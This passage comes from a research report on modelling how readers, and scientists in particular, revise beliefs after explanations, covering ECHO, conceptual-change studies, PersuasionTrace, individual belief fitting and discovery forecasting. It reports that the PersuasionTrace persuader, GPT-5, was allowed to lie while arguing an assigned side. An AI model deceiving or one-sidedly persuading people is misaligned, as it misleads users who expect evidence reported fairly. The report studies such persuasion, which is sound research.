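| 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.283 | 0.285 | 0.136 | 0.027 |
| 25 | 0.465 | 0.469 | 0.409 | −0.005 |
| Settled | 0.564 | 0.524 | 0.617 | −0.244 |

Belief in pathway B rises a little at first, because the pathway explains something, but falls as belief in pathway A grows. Result 3 ends up slightly less believed than the other two results because it is linked to a rejected hypothesis.

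Now suppose a colleague points out that pathway B would also explain the first two results. With these two links added, both hypotheses settle at 0.47. Pathway A has lost about a quarter of its activation because of an argument, without any new experiment. A Bayesian can say that the researcher had underestimated how probable those two results were under pathway B. But Bayes' rule takes such probabilities as given and does not describe how anyone discovers that one of them was wrong.

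ECHO's activations are not probabilities. Someone has to tell the program what explains what, and this network gives a decisive result the same weight as a marginal one. Thagard shows how to translate ECHO into a network of probabilities, but the translation requires many conditional probabilities that nobody is likely to have, so he regards ECHO as a workable approximation to probabilistic reasoning. According to the survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), ECHO's output agrees with how people judge explanations.

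### When the concepts have to change

ECHO changes the acceptability of a fixed set of propositions, but sometimes a learner has to replace the concepts that make up those propositions. *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception* (Posner, Strike and colleagues, 1982) draws on the philosophy of science to propose four conditions for this. People must be dissatisfied with their current concept, usually because it has left many problems unsolved. They must be able to understand the new one. They must find it plausible, meaning that it seems able to solve those problems and fits what else they know. Physicists before the 20th century, for example, resisted geologists' estimates of the Earth's age because they knew of nothing that could have kept the sun burning for so long. Finally, the new concept should seem likely to lead to further research.

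Posner and colleagues illustrated these conditions with interviews about Einstein's special theory of relativity. A student new to the subject read an explanation of how two observers synchronize their clocks, and repeated it fluently without comparing it to her own earlier attempt at the problem. A physics instructor who had never taught relativity gave a less complete account of the same passage, having read it mainly to find out what was wrong with their own solution. The student would have done better on a memory test. Posner and colleagues also pointed out that people can apply the formulas of relativity without revising their ideas of space and time.

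Some kinds of mistakes are harder to correct than others. Chi (2008), in *Three Types of Conceptual Change*, starts with single false beliefs, such as that all blood vessels have valves. Twelve eighth-grade students held 31 stable false beliefs of this kind about blood circulation. After reading a text that directly contradicted these beliefs, the students corrected 71% of them.

A flawed mental model is harder to fix, because its parts support one another. The heart sends blood to the lungs for oxygen and then, in a second loop, to the rest of the body, but about half the participants in Chi's studies thought that blood gets its oxygen in the heart and travels around the body in a single loop. A student with the single-loop model can read, correctly, that the right side of the heart pumps blood to the lungs and notice no conflict, because the student assumes that the blood is delivering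 oxygen there, as it does everywhere else (Chi, 2013, *Two Kinds and Four Sub-Types of Misconceived Knowledge, Ways to Change It*). Still, five of eight students with this model reached the correct one after explaining a text to themselves as they read it. Gadgil, Nokes-Malach and Chi, in *Effectiveness of holistic mental model confrontation in driving conceptual change*, had more success when students compared their own flawed model with an expert's than when they explained the expert's model alone.

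In Chi's account, the errors hardest to correct are category mistakes. A student may think that coldness flows out of ice into water, or that a thrown ball contains a force. Telling the student that the ball contains no force does little good, because it still treats force as something a ball could contain. The student has to move force into another category, and sometimes doesn't have that category yet. Many people explain a pattern by looking for something that controls it, and have no ready concept of a process like diffusion, in which all the molecules play the same part and the pattern emerges from their collisions.

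Learners also blend old and new ideas. Stella Vosniadou and William Brewer found in 1992 that young children tend to think the Earth is flat. When adults tell them it is round, some conclude that it is a flat disc, and others decide that there are two Earths, a flat one where people live and a round one up in space. Both groups could truthfully agree that the Earth is round, so finding out what they mean requires another question, such as whether a person could fall off the edge. In a commentary on theories of conceptual change, Mayer calls Vosniadou's account the "synthetic meaning view".

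Most of this evidence comes from students learning settled science, where the teacher knows the right answer. At the frontier of research, possibly nobody knows the right answer, and an idea that looks like a category mistake could turn out to be the better theory.

### What people do with results that don't fit

In *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition*, Chinn and Brewer (1993) collected cases from classrooms, laboratories and the history of science in which people encountered data that contradicted their theories. They sorted the reactions into seven kinds by whether people accepted the data, explained them and changed their theories.

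| Response | Accept the data? | Explain them? | Change the theory? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | No | No | No | Paleontologists discussed mass extinctions without mentioning the iridium that pointed to a meteor |
| Reject | No | Explain them away | No | Students saw equal current on both sides of a light bulb and blamed the equipment |
| Exclude | Leave it open | No | No | For decades, scientists could treat the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid as some other field's problem |
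| Put on hold | Yes | Not yet | No | Astronomers kept Newton's theory although Mercury's orbit did not fit it |
| Reinterpret | Yes | Yes | No | Critics of the meteor theory said the iridium had seeped down from the rock above |
| Adjust the edges | Yes | Yes | Slightly | An opponent of Galileo put the moon's mountains inside a perfect, transparent sphere |
| Change theories | Yes | Yes | Yes | Chemists gave up phlogiston for oxygen |

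Chinn and Brewer (1998) later tested this list in *An Empirical Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* and added an eighth response, being unsure whether the data are valid.

Several of these responses could leave a researcher's confidence unchanged, but they call for different follow-ups. If another laboratory gets the same result on a different machine, someone who blamed the instrument may change their mind, but someone who thinks the result lies outside the theory won't, because they never doubted the result. An assistant would learn more by asking the researcher what they made of the result than by asking for a second probability estimate.

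Most of these responses protect the old theory, but they aren't necessarily irrational. Chinn and Brewer quote the physicist Richard Muller, who estimated that a scientist who dismisses every claim of a great discovery will be right 95% of the time. The evidence on how often scientists resist changing their theories is mixed. Chinn and Brewer argue that scientists and students react in fundamentally the same ways, but their selected historical cases can show only that a response occurs, not how common it is. Trickett, Trafton and Schunn note that other case studies found that famous scientists habitually followed up surprising results.

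### Theories or fragments?

Chi and Vosniadou think that many beginners have something like a theory, mistaken but fairly coherent, which they use to answer one question after another. diSessa (2002) disagrees, arguing that a beginner has many separate ideas of various kinds and becomes an expert by modifying and combining them.

For someone building a belief model, the dispute is about how well one answer predicts the next. A student who really has the single-loop model of circulation should make the same error on every question that depends on it, and Chi uses extra questions to check this. If the student has only fragments, each answer will depend on which fragments the question's wording brings to mind. Chinn and Brewer describe research in which children applied one set of physical principles in outer space, another to falling objects and a third to objects on the ground. They interpret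 this as children splitting a theory into parts to protect it, but the finding fits diSessa's view at least as well.

Both views could be right about different people and topics. A biochemist may have a coherent theory of pathway A but only disconnected ideas about statistics. The assistant can find out which view applies by asking about the same idea in several settings. If the answers agree, it can correct the underlying assumption. If they vary, it may do better to start from a setting where the researcher already reasons well and extend that reasoning to the others.

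### The feeling of understanding

Asking readers whether an explanation worked is easy but unreliable, because people judge their own understanding badly. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

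*Motivated to learn* (Liquin and Lombrozo, 2022) examined what makes an explanation satisfying. Across five studies, people read answers to questions such as why some stars explode. They were more satisfied the more they thought they had learned, but their satisfaction was only tenuously related to how much they had actually learned, as measured by tests. The studies also examined an older finding that people prefer explanations of behavior that include some neuroscience, even if experts consider it irrelevant. This preference was fully explained by readers' mistaken sense that they had learned more. Satisfaction was still useful in one way, since it went with more curiosity about related questions.

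Scientific training may offer little protection against false explanations. In *Intelligibility is Necessary for Scientific Explanation, but Accuracy May Not Be*, Braverman, Clevenger and colleagues asked people to rate whether various accounts of natural events counted as explanations, on a scale from −3 to 3. People with little science training rated accurate accounts 1.3 on average and accounts that later proved false −0.1. Those who had taken at least five college science courses rated them 0.8 and 0.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, the trained groups were small, so the study could have missed a real difference, and people can call an account an explanation without believing it.

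People are also drawn to simple explanations, often with good reason. Suppose a researcher's cells are growing slowly and staining badly. A bad batch of growth medium, which happens one time in 100, would explain both problems. So would a contaminated culture together with an expired stain. If each of those happens independently one time in 50, the chance of both is 1 in 2,500, so the bad batch is 25 times as probable. *From Probability to Consilience* (2020) argues more generally that explanatory values such as simplicity are ways of carrying out Bayesian reasoning. Liquin and Lombrozo mention a related suggestion, that people value simple and broad explanations because these are more likely to apply to new cases.

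But the simpler explanation's advantage depends on how common each cause is. If contamination and expired stain each turn up one time in five, the chance of both is 1 in 25, and the two-cause explanation is four times as probable as the bad batch. In experiments from 2007, Lombrozo found that people needed disproportionately strong evidence before they preferred two causes to one. Preferring simpler explanations seems to be a sound rule that people apply too strongly. An assistant that offers a single cause should therefore also say how common the alternatives are.

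### Measuring model integration

If a researcher has fitted an explanation into their picture of a subject, their predictions should change. The simplest test is to collect predictions before and after the explanation, including some on questions it doesn't mention. The best questions are those that the old and new pictures answer differently, like the one about the edge of the Earth. The test should also include questions that the explanation has no bearing on, because a researcher who changes those answers too may just have become more agreeable.

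A comparison group should learn only the conclusion. Suppose researchers give an average probability of 0.6 that the drug will work in cells without the enzyme. Those who then hear only that the drug acts through pathway A might still say 0.6, while those who hear how it blocks the enzyme might drop to 0.1. If neither group changes its estimate of whether the drug dissolves in water, the drop of 0.5 is a fair measure of what the explanation added. This design requires only a questionnaire.

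A reader might change their predictions just by memorizing a rule, so a second test is whether they can transfer the reasoning to problems that look different. The researcher might have to work out why a different drug fails in a different tissue, a problem that requires the same reasoning but shares none of the wording. The student who recited the passage on clocks might well have failed such a test. A study of chess grandmasters used new positions to test for transfer.

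The third test is whether the new belief persists. Chinn and Brewer note that students often keep school science separate from their ideas about how the world really works, so they can give the right answer in class and the old one elsewhere. A fair test would come weeks later, with new questions and without the explanation available, preferably during the researcher's own work. It would be a good sign if the researcher, unprompted, ordered cells that lack the enzyme as a control.

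A person can pass all three tests with a false explanation. For example, the single-loop model of blood circulation is false, but it produces definite predictions, carries over to new questions and can last for years. Model integration measures only how thoroughly a person has absorbed an explanation, so a builder also has to compare the new predictions with what actually happens.

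## Building and checking a model of a person's belief changes

To build a belief model, a developer chooses a way to represent beliefs, measures real people's beliefs before and after messages, fits the model to those measurements, and checks its forecasts on people or messages not used in the fitting. PersuasionTrace, which Moore and colleagues released in June 2026, covers most of this work for everyday opinions. It records conversations in which an AI tries to change someone's mind and includes a simulated reader whose beliefs change from one message to the next.

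### Representing beliefs

Moore and colleagues used a Bayesian network, a set of claims joined by arrows, in which each claim's probability depends on the claims that point to it. They chose a network because a single degree of belief, updated with weights like α and β, can't show which other beliefs will change along with it. Their network for the proposition "Social media are making people stupid" includes the beliefs that scrolling through feeds shortens attention spans and that teaching digital literacy undoes some of the harm. A message about attention spans can change the probability of the proposition without mentioning the proposition itself.

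Language models built these networks. For each of 27 propositions, one model wrote four beliefs that could explain why people disagree about it and drew the arrows between the claims. A second model then answered a true-or-false survey as if it were a randomly chosen American adult. The four beliefs and the proposition allow 2⁵ = 32 sets of answers, and the probabilities of these sets determined how strongly the network's claims depend on one another.

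The connections therefore reflect what language models expect Americans to think, and none come from the participants. That may be good enough for opinions about social media, but a randomly chosen adult has no opinion about pathway A, so a developer would have to ask the researcher which other claims bear on it. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that building a network for every proposition may be impractical and people may differ in which beliefs matter to them.

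Researchers who study robot planning build systems that store a person's beliefs about the robot's goal, what its actions require and the current state of the world. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that may topple over unless it tucks in its arm and crouches before moving. Someone who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block, move and put the block down, so tucking in its arm looks pointless. The system compares its own model of the task with its model of the person's understanding, then searches for the smallest set of corrections that would make its plan the best one in the person's model too. In this example, the only correction needed is that moving requires a tucked arm. The later book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) also defines an explanation as an update to the person's model.

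The smallest explanation can be undone by evidence it leaves out. Suppose an assistant has good overall evidence that the drug acts through pathway A, and convinces a researcher by reporting one positive test. If the researcher then finds a negative test that the assistant had but left out, they may well change their mind back, even though the assistant has further evidence that outweighs the negative test. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no other information the system has could undo it. Monotonic explanations are longer, but a researcher who will go on reading the literature probably needs one.

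All of this depends on knowing the person's model. Chakraborti and colleagues explicitly assumed that the robot had it. Five years later, Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, surveyed systems that use a model of a person to decide what to tell that person about a task, and found that they still assumed this model was correct. There is often more than one smallest explanation. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), people value some of them more than others, even when the theory treats them as equivalent. The experiments on Tom's orange juice also showed that people who receive an explanation don't necessarily make only the corrections it contains.

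The approach worked fairly well in a setting where the experimenters controlled what people knew. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in a follow-up also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, gave people a map of a building that no longer matched the one a rescue robot was using. In the first study, 22 people explained the robot's routes to a teammate who had the outdated map. Those with no limit on length mostly listed every difference between the maps, while those who had to be brief mostly gave the smallest sufficient set. In the second study, 27 people judged whether the robot's routes were the best available, and those who asked for corrections to their map usually judged correctly. An AI research assistant would need a model of how a researcher sees their field, which is much harder to obtain than a map.

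### Measuring before, during and after

Moore and colleagues collected 255 conversations, each with a different American from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants first rated their agreement with a proposition from 0 to 100. GPT-5 then argued for the proposition if their rating was 50 or less, and against it otherwise. Participants rated the proposition again after each of GPT-5's messages (usually four), and once more at the end.

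Nine participants formed a control group, who rated a standard proposition but talked about something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats. Another 32 discussed a standard proposition, 106 discussed a decision in their own lives (such as leaving a stressful job), and 24 spoke aloud instead of typing. All three groups moved significantly further toward the persuader's side than the control group did. The remaining 84 discussed whether social media are making people stupid, and rated the related beliefs in the network before and after the conversation.

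Moore and colleagues sorted those 84 people into two groups. One group of 44 hardly changed, ending an average of 0.039 closer to the persuader's side on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 40 ended an average of 0.437 closer. They moved furthest early in the conversation and then drifted part of the way back. Ratings taken only before and after would not have shown this, so it helps to measure during the conversation too.

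The average shift across all 84 people was about 0.23, but a model that predicted this shift for everyone would be wrong by about 0.2 for a typical member of either group. The division into exactly two groups is less certain, because the sorting method returns however many groups the analyst requests. Moore and colleagues also note that the groups mostly reflect how far people shifted, so larger studies are needed to establish whether distinct kinds of updaters exist. In the map study, Chakraborti and colleagues found a similar split in a different behavior. Some people usually asked for an explanation of a puzzling route, while others usually risked not asking, with few in between.

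Moore and colleagues warn that participants who are asked repeatedly may hold their ratings steady because they know another question is coming. A developer could check for this by asking a random half of participants only at the start and the end, then comparing the two halves' final ratings.

Moore and colleagues told their persuader, GPT-5, to argue only for its assigned side and allowed it to lie. The data therefore show how people respond to an advocate, and researchers may respond quite differently to an assistant they expect to report evidence fairly.

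### From a message to a new belief

The simulated reader in PersuasionTrace handles each message in three stages. A language model first splits the message into at most five claims and scores each one. Fixed equations then update the probabilities in the network. Finally, a language model writes the reader's reply, using the new probabilities and the conversation so far.

The scores for a claim are its direction p, from 0 (it works against the persuader's goal) to 1 (it supports the goal), and its relevance r, also from 0 to 1, to each belief it bears on. The claim also has a force φ, which depends on how much it appeals to logic, emotion or authority and on how susceptible the reader is to each. In the update equations, u is the direction rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and f is the strength of the push on a particular belief:

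u = 2 × (p − 0.5)

f = (φ / 3) × r

likelihood ratio = 1 + f × u, if u is positive

likelihood ratio = 1 / (1 + f × |u|), if u is negative

The likelihood ratio does the same job here as in the drug example.

Suppose the persuader argues that social media are making people stupid, and writes that heavy users in several studies struggled to finish long articles. Moore and colleagues' prompts contain sample scores that suit this claim: 0.82 for direction, 0.9 for relevance to the belief about attention spans, 0.7 for relevance to the proposition itself, and 0.85 for appeal to logic. In their simulations, each reader responded to only one kind of appeal. For a reader who responds only to logic, if we assume that φ is the sum of each appeal's score times the reader's susceptibility to it, φ is 0.85 and u is 0.64. For the belief about attention spans, f is 0.85 / 3 × 0.9 = 0.255, which gives a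 likelihood ratio of 1.16. For the proposition, f is 0.198 and the ratio is 1.13.

In the sample values, the reader starts at 50% on both the proposition and the belief about attention spans. The proposition is 66% likely if that belief is true and 34% likely if it is false. The program multiplies the probability of each combination of true and false by the ratios that apply to it, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

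| Do feeds shorten attention spans? | Are social media making people stupid? | Before | Multiplied by | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.330 | 1.16 × 1.13 | 0.376 |
| Yes | No | 0.170 | 1.16 | 0.172 |
| No | Yes | 0.170 | 1.13 | 0.166 |
| No | No | 0.330 | 1 | 0.286 |

Adding the two rows where the proposition is true gives a probability of 0.54, up from 0.50. If the claim had been relevant only to attention spans, the proposition's probability would still have risen slightly, to 0.51. A claim can also affect the link between two beliefs, which this example leaves out.

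These equations would need changes to describe a researcher. Under the assumption about φ, a single claim can at most double the odds of a belief, and for a reader who responds only to logic, it can multiply them by at most 4/3. A report of the positive drug test, which should multiply the odds by 4, could never have its full effect. More seriously, a claim's force comes from its wording. The equations have no term for how probable the evidence would be if the proposition were false, so an invented study affects this reader as much as a real one with the same wording. A belief model for scientists needs that term to distinguish strong evidence from weak.

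### Fitting individuals

PersuasionTrace has little to fit, because it computes updates from fixed equations and scores assigned by a language model. In *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025) instead fitted a model to each of 184 people. Participants debated with an AI assistant whether a fictional venue would suit a company event. In each of up to five rounds, they rated their confidence in the assistant's argument, chose a counterargument and ranked four overall views of the venue.

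The method, called Persona, gives each person two numbers. The number s is the confidence they report when an argument seems as likely to be true as false, and r describes how far their other ratings depart from a straight line. Persona uses them to convert a reported confidence σ into a probability p:

p = ½ + ½ × ((σ − s) / (1 − s))^(1/r), if σ is above s

A similar formula covers lower ratings. If someone reports a confidence of 0.6, with s = 0.5 and r = 1.5, the formula gives a probability of about 0.67. Suppose there are eight possible views of the venue, each starting at a probability of 0.125, and two of them agree with the argument. Persona divides the 0.67 between those two and the remaining 0.33 among the other six, so the two that agree get about 0.34 each and the others get about 0.055 each.

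Tang and colleagues tried 72 combinations of s and r for each person, kept the one that best reproduced the person's earlier rankings, and used it to predict their next ranking. These personal fits predicted better than a single shared fit in rounds two, three and four, but not significantly better in round five. Their predictions also improved as the person completed more rounds. However, personal fits were no better than the same updates without s and r at estimating how much people believed particular arguments.

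The individual differences therefore seem real but modest, at least over a few minutes. Persona also needs the person's confidence rating for each argument before it can update. It can track someone's beliefs during a debate, but to forecast their reaction to an argument they haven't read, a developer would have to add a second model that predicts that rating.

With so few answers per person, a sensible compromise is to start each person's model at the group's average settings and adjust it to fit their own answers as these accumulate. Statisticians call this partial pooling. It would suit an assistant that knows little about a new user but works with them for months.

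### Fitting averages

Much of the best predictive work forecasts the answers of groups. One example is the theory in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) that people interpret an explanation by comparing it with the one they would have given themselves. In the study, participants saw a picture and guessed which of two labels, such as "toaster" or "quill", an AI had given it. Some also saw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the picture that most influenced the AI.

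The theory applies Bayes' rule. The prior is how often people choose each label without the map. For the likelihoods, Yang and colleagues asked other participants to outline the parts of the picture that mattered for each label, then measured how closely the AI's map resembled the average outline. With two labels, the likelihood ratio simplifies to

e^(λ × (similarity to the "quill" outline − similarity to the "toaster" outline))

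where λ, the only number they had to fit, sets how much similarity matters. Suppose people give "quill" a probability of 0.3, the map has a similarity of 0.8 to their outline for a quill and 0.3 to their outline for a toaster, and λ is 4. The ratio is e², or about 7.4, and the probability of "quill" rises to 0.76.

Across 89 pictures, the theory's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with people's answers. For 33 pictures the map made people worse at guessing the AI's label, and the theory captured this effect too. An assistant could use such a model to notice in advance that an accurate explanation will mislead its reader. To apply the theory to the drug, a developer could ask researchers how they would explain the results if pathway A were responsible, and how they would if pathway B were. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that collecting people's own explanations makes the method hard to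 scale up. The theory also predicts only the average participant's answers.

In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to generate its own explanations of how people choose. They used a large collection of people's choices between gambles. In one problem, people could take $27 for certain or a gamble that paid $25 with 90% probability and $92 with 10% probability, and about 71% took the gamble. For each problem, the model generated 12 answers, each with its reasoning and a forecast of the share of people who would choose each option. The main reward was 1 minus the forecast's error, so a forecast that 60% would take this gamble would score 0.89. Training then made the answers that scored above the average of the 12 more likely.

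On 1,462 new problems, the trained model's forecasts were typically off by about 12 percentage points. Simpler training on the shares alone did about as well, and an earlier neural network built for gambles had done slightly better. The new method's advantage is that it also produces written reasoning. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the human choices with those of an artificial agent that always took the gamble with the higher average payoff, the reasoning changed to match, so it does respond to the data. But reasoning that helps forecast a 71% share may not describe how any one person decided.

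The same training could work on beliefs, with the model predicting a reader's posterior instead of the share of people who took the gamble. The developer would have to keep each person's answer separate, because a reward based on the group's average would train the model to forecast a shift of 0.23 for each of the 84 people in PersuasionTrace, even though some hardly changed their beliefs and others changed them a lot.

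### Copying an ideal Bayesian

Another option is to train a language model on the updates people ought to make. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) did this in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In their task, an assistant recommends one of three flights, learns which the user preferred, and tries again with new flights. Each of 624 simulated users had fixed preferences about features such as price and number of stops. A program applied Bayes' rule exactly, starting with every set of preferences equally likely and ruling some out after each choice. After five rounds, it picked the user's preferred flight 81% of the time.

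Qiu and colleagues trained language models either on the exact program's recommendations, which were often wrong in early rounds, or on the correct answers.

| Language model | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The figures are for accuracy after the fifth round, and random guessing would give 33%. Models did better when they copied a good reasoner's mistakes than when they copied the right answers, probably because they learned from the mistakes how to guess sensibly from little evidence. The improvement carried over to choosing hotels and shopping for real products.

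It was less impressive with 500 real people, whose choices did not always match the preferences they had stated. Untrained models also did well with them from the start, because most people want similar things, such as cheaper flights. Those models did not improve as they saw more choices, but the trained models did, and they handled inconsistent people better than the exact program did.

In this task, the users' preferences stay fixed while the assistant's beliefs about the user change. The method could help an assistant infer a researcher's prior, or their trust in the assistant, from a few answers. It would be poor at forecasting how the researcher updates, and Qiu and colleagues were not trying to reproduce human behavior. A model that perfectly copied an ideal Bayesian would have forecast the beliefs of McDiarmid's psychologists badly.

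### Checking the forecasts

Moore and colleagues tested their simulated reader in several ways, with mixed results. In the first, the human-likeness test mentioned earlier, GPT-5.4 read 50 conversations from each source, together with the belief ratings. The network averaged 81.3 out of 100, real people 80.0 and a plain language model 64.7. A language model with the network described in its prompt scored 64.2, so the description alone did not help.

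The judge was a language model and real people scored only 80, so the scale presumably measures how closely a reader matches a language model's idea of a person. Asking people to judge the same conversations would be worthwhile, because it would take little time and might change the result.

In a second test, Moore and colleagues measured accuracy by starting each simulated reader with the beliefs of a real participant in the social media conversations. They then compared its final beliefs with those of real people whose beliefs had started in the same ranges. The error combines differences in the final belief in the proposition, the final related beliefs and the changes in those related beliefs.

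| Forecast | Average error, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 0.1429 |
| Language model with the network in its prompt | 0.1450 |
| Plain language model | 0.1454 |
| Another person who started in the same ranges | 0.1507 |

The network beat the plain language model by a quarter of a point on the 0–100 scale, in a test that used a single proposition. Moore and colleagues treat this as a pilot result. All three simulated readers predicted a person's answers slightly better than another person's answers did, but that is easy to do, because a forecast near the middle of a group's answers will usually miss by less than the answer of a randomly chosen member.

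Accuracy matters more than a convincing manner in an assistant that advises real researchers, so the second test deserves more weight. On that test, the explicit network has not yet clearly improved forecasts of what people will believe.

The network did have an advantage against the persuader that only repeats its position, which moved plain language models too easily. In a conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5's arguments left one plain language model at 0.03, almost where it started, while bare assertion moved it to 0.92. Over all the matched cases, bare assertion moved the plain language model 0.076 further than GPT-5's arguments did, but moved the network 0.069 less than those arguments did.

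This result follows largely from the network's design. A bare assertion makes almost no appeal to logic, emotion or authority, so its force φ is close to zero and the simulated beliefs hardly change. The human study didn't test whether people are equally unmoved, because no participant talked to the persuader that only made assertions. A developer could add that condition with a few dozen more conversations.

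Simulated readers can also favor one side. Moore and colleagues paired conversations for and against the same proposition, with mirrored starting beliefs. When the proposition was that felons should regain the right to vote, the belief of the language model with the network in its prompt rose from 0.01 to 0.93 when the persuader argued in favor, but stayed at 0.99 when the persuader argued against. On average, the shifts in the two directions differed by 0.077 for the network, 0.154 for the plain language model and 0.236 for the language model with the network in its prompt. For a research assistant, a similar fault would be a simulated reader that accepts arguments for a fashionable theory more easily than arguments against it. The same checks would make sense for other simulated readers, including the one Band and colleagues used for calibration training.

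### What to hold back

The studies described here tested their models on quite different kinds of new material, so success in one says little about another.

| Study | What the model predicts | What was new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | Beliefs after a conversation | The participants, all discussing one proposition |
| Tang and colleagues | One person's ranking of four views | Later rounds with the same person |
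| Yang and colleagues | The average guess about an AI's label | One picture at a time |
| Zhu and colleagues | The share of people choosing each gamble | Gambles |
| Qiu and colleagues | One person's choice of flight | Flights and people |

A developer should test the model on people and subjects left entirely out of the fitting data, because an assistant will encounter new researchers, new subjects and new arguments at the same time. If the same person's answers appear in both the fitting data and the test data, a model can score well by learning that this person tends to answer around 0.7, without learning anything about how they respond to evidence.

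The forecasts also need to be compared with two simple baselines, and a belief model that can't beat both has learned nothing useful about the message or the reader. The first baseline predicts that the person's belief won't change, which would be hard to beat for about half of the 84 people in the social media conversations. The second predicts that everyone's belief will shift by the group's average. Yang and colleagues included a baseline of the first kind, a version of their theory that ignored the explanation, and the full theory predicted people's answers significantly better.

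Some people may change their beliefs while others hardly do, so the model should forecast a probability for each possible outcome. For a new reader in the social media conversations, it might forecast about a 50% chance of hardly any change and a 50% chance of a shift of around 0.4. The developer can then check whether about half of such readers hardly change their beliefs. The assistant could also ask a reader a question or two to find out which group they probably belong to.

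### From crowd workers to scientists

Nearly all of these data come from people giving quick answers on subjects where they have no special knowledge. Moore and colleagues chose matters of opinion because they were concerned that, when people have weak views, the outcome of a conversation about facts might depend mainly on whether they trust the persuader. A researcher reading an assistant's report on an unfamiliar specialty often has weak views too, so a belief model for researchers needs a measure of trust in the source. PersuasionTrace captures this trust only through the reader's susceptibility to authority.

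Questions of opinion also have no correct answer, so these conversations can't show whether people moved toward the truth. In the drug case, an experiment can eventually settle the question.

A model fitted to crowd workers could also overestimate how much experts will revise their beliefs, if scientists discount an AI's advice as the professional forecasters did. It could also underestimate how much they will, because an expert who recognizes a decisive result may change their mind at once.

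McDiarmid's data on psychologists and replications offer a better starting point. A developer could fit a model to most of the psychologists' responses to two of the three findings, then forecast how the remaining psychologists responded to the third. This would test the model on new people and a new topic at almost no cost, though the test would not involve conversation or AI.

The next step would be a small study with working scientists. Each would rate how strongly they believe a claim from their own field and some related predictions, and how much they trust the assistant, then read a new result and answer again. The data will be slow to collect because few people are experts on any one claim and their time is expensive. Records of what scientific communities publish and cite are far more plentiful, but they rarely show what any one reader believed before seeing a result.

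## Learning what scientists pursue, cite and discover

Individual researchers' beliefs are rarely recorded, so developers have used evidence of scientists' collective judgement as labels (the outcomes treated as right answers when training or testing a system). Three systems rely on the connections that scientists later publish or test, the citations that papers receive, and the ratings that authors give to AI-written hypotheses. These labels all reflect real expertise, but what a system learns from them depends on what each one measures.

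### Forecasting discoveries from who knows what

In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, Sourati and Evans (2023) tried to predict the next materials that scientists would connect with a useful property, such as the ability to turn heat into electricity or treat a disease. An earlier program had done this from the text of papers alone. Sourati and Evans added data on who wrote each paper, reasoning that scientists are more likely to think of a connection if they, or people they have worked with, know about both the material and the property.

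Their program builds a network in which each paper links its authors with the materials and properties named in its title or abstract. It then takes random walks of up to 20 steps through the network. A walk might start at ferroelectricity, an electric polarization that can be reversed. The program picks a random paper that mentions ferroelectricity, then a random author or material from that paper, then another paper involving that author or material, and so on. If someone who studies ferroelectricity once worked with lead titanate, a walk can reach lead titanate through that person, even if no paper mentions both. After 250,000 walks, the program deletes the authors and treats each remaining sequence as a sentence. It then applies a word embedding, a standard language tool that gives similar coordinates to words that often appear near each other. The predictions are the 50 materials closest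 to the property.

Sourati and Evans gave the program only papers from before a cutoff date and compared its predictions with what scientists published later. With a cutoff of 2001, its predictions for three energy-related properties were right about twice as often as those of the text-based program. In a search for new uses for about 4,000 existing drugs, its precision was 43% higher. It also ranked authors by how likely they were to make a discovery. Of the 50 it ranked highest for thermoelectric or ferroelectric materials, 40% published such a discovery a year later.

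Walks that skipped authors still beat the text-based program, so some of the improvement came from ignoring most of the text. But in a separate test with a neural network, including authors raised precision from 48% to 62% for thermoelectric materials and from 58% to 74% for photovoltaic ones. Including them helped most when there were few papers on a property.

With a cutoff at the start of 2020, the program predicted 50 therapies and vaccines for COVID-19. Of these, 38% entered a clinical trial within a year, compared with 10% for the text-based program. (The abstract describes the improvement as up to 400%, but an increase from 10% to 38% is 280%.) By August 2021, about 7% of all the drugs in the pool had entered a trial, so the text-based program had done little better than chance.

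A prediction counted as a success if the drug entered a trial, "regardless of the studies' results". The program's hits included vitamin D, zinc and progesterone. Hydroxychloroquine, which entered many trials in 2020 but did not help hospitalized patients, would also count as a success. The 38% therefore measures how well the program predicted what medical researchers would think worth testing, not how many of the treatments worked.

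The progesterone case shows how closely the program could follow researchers' thinking. Hardly any papers linked the hormone to coronaviruses before 2020, but the walks often connected the two through papers on sex differences in disease. Researchers later began two trials because fewer women than men were dying of COVID-19 and progesterone might calm the immune system. The program had already found 75% of the papers from the previous five years that one of the trials cited.

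The labels in the other tests also have weaknesses. For the energy materials, the first paper to mention a material together with words for the property counted as a discovery, so a report that a compound is *not* ferroelectric could count. The drug test had the label closest to the truth, since expert curators had linked each drug to a disease. The new program gained least in that test, but the tasks differ in too many ways to know why.

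### Hypotheses that people would miss

The information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of papers linked Raynaud's disorder, a circulation problem, to thick blood, while another reported that fish oil makes blood less thick. No scientist worked in both areas, so nobody had proposed treating the disorder with fish oil. Swanson proposed it, and experiments later supported the idea.

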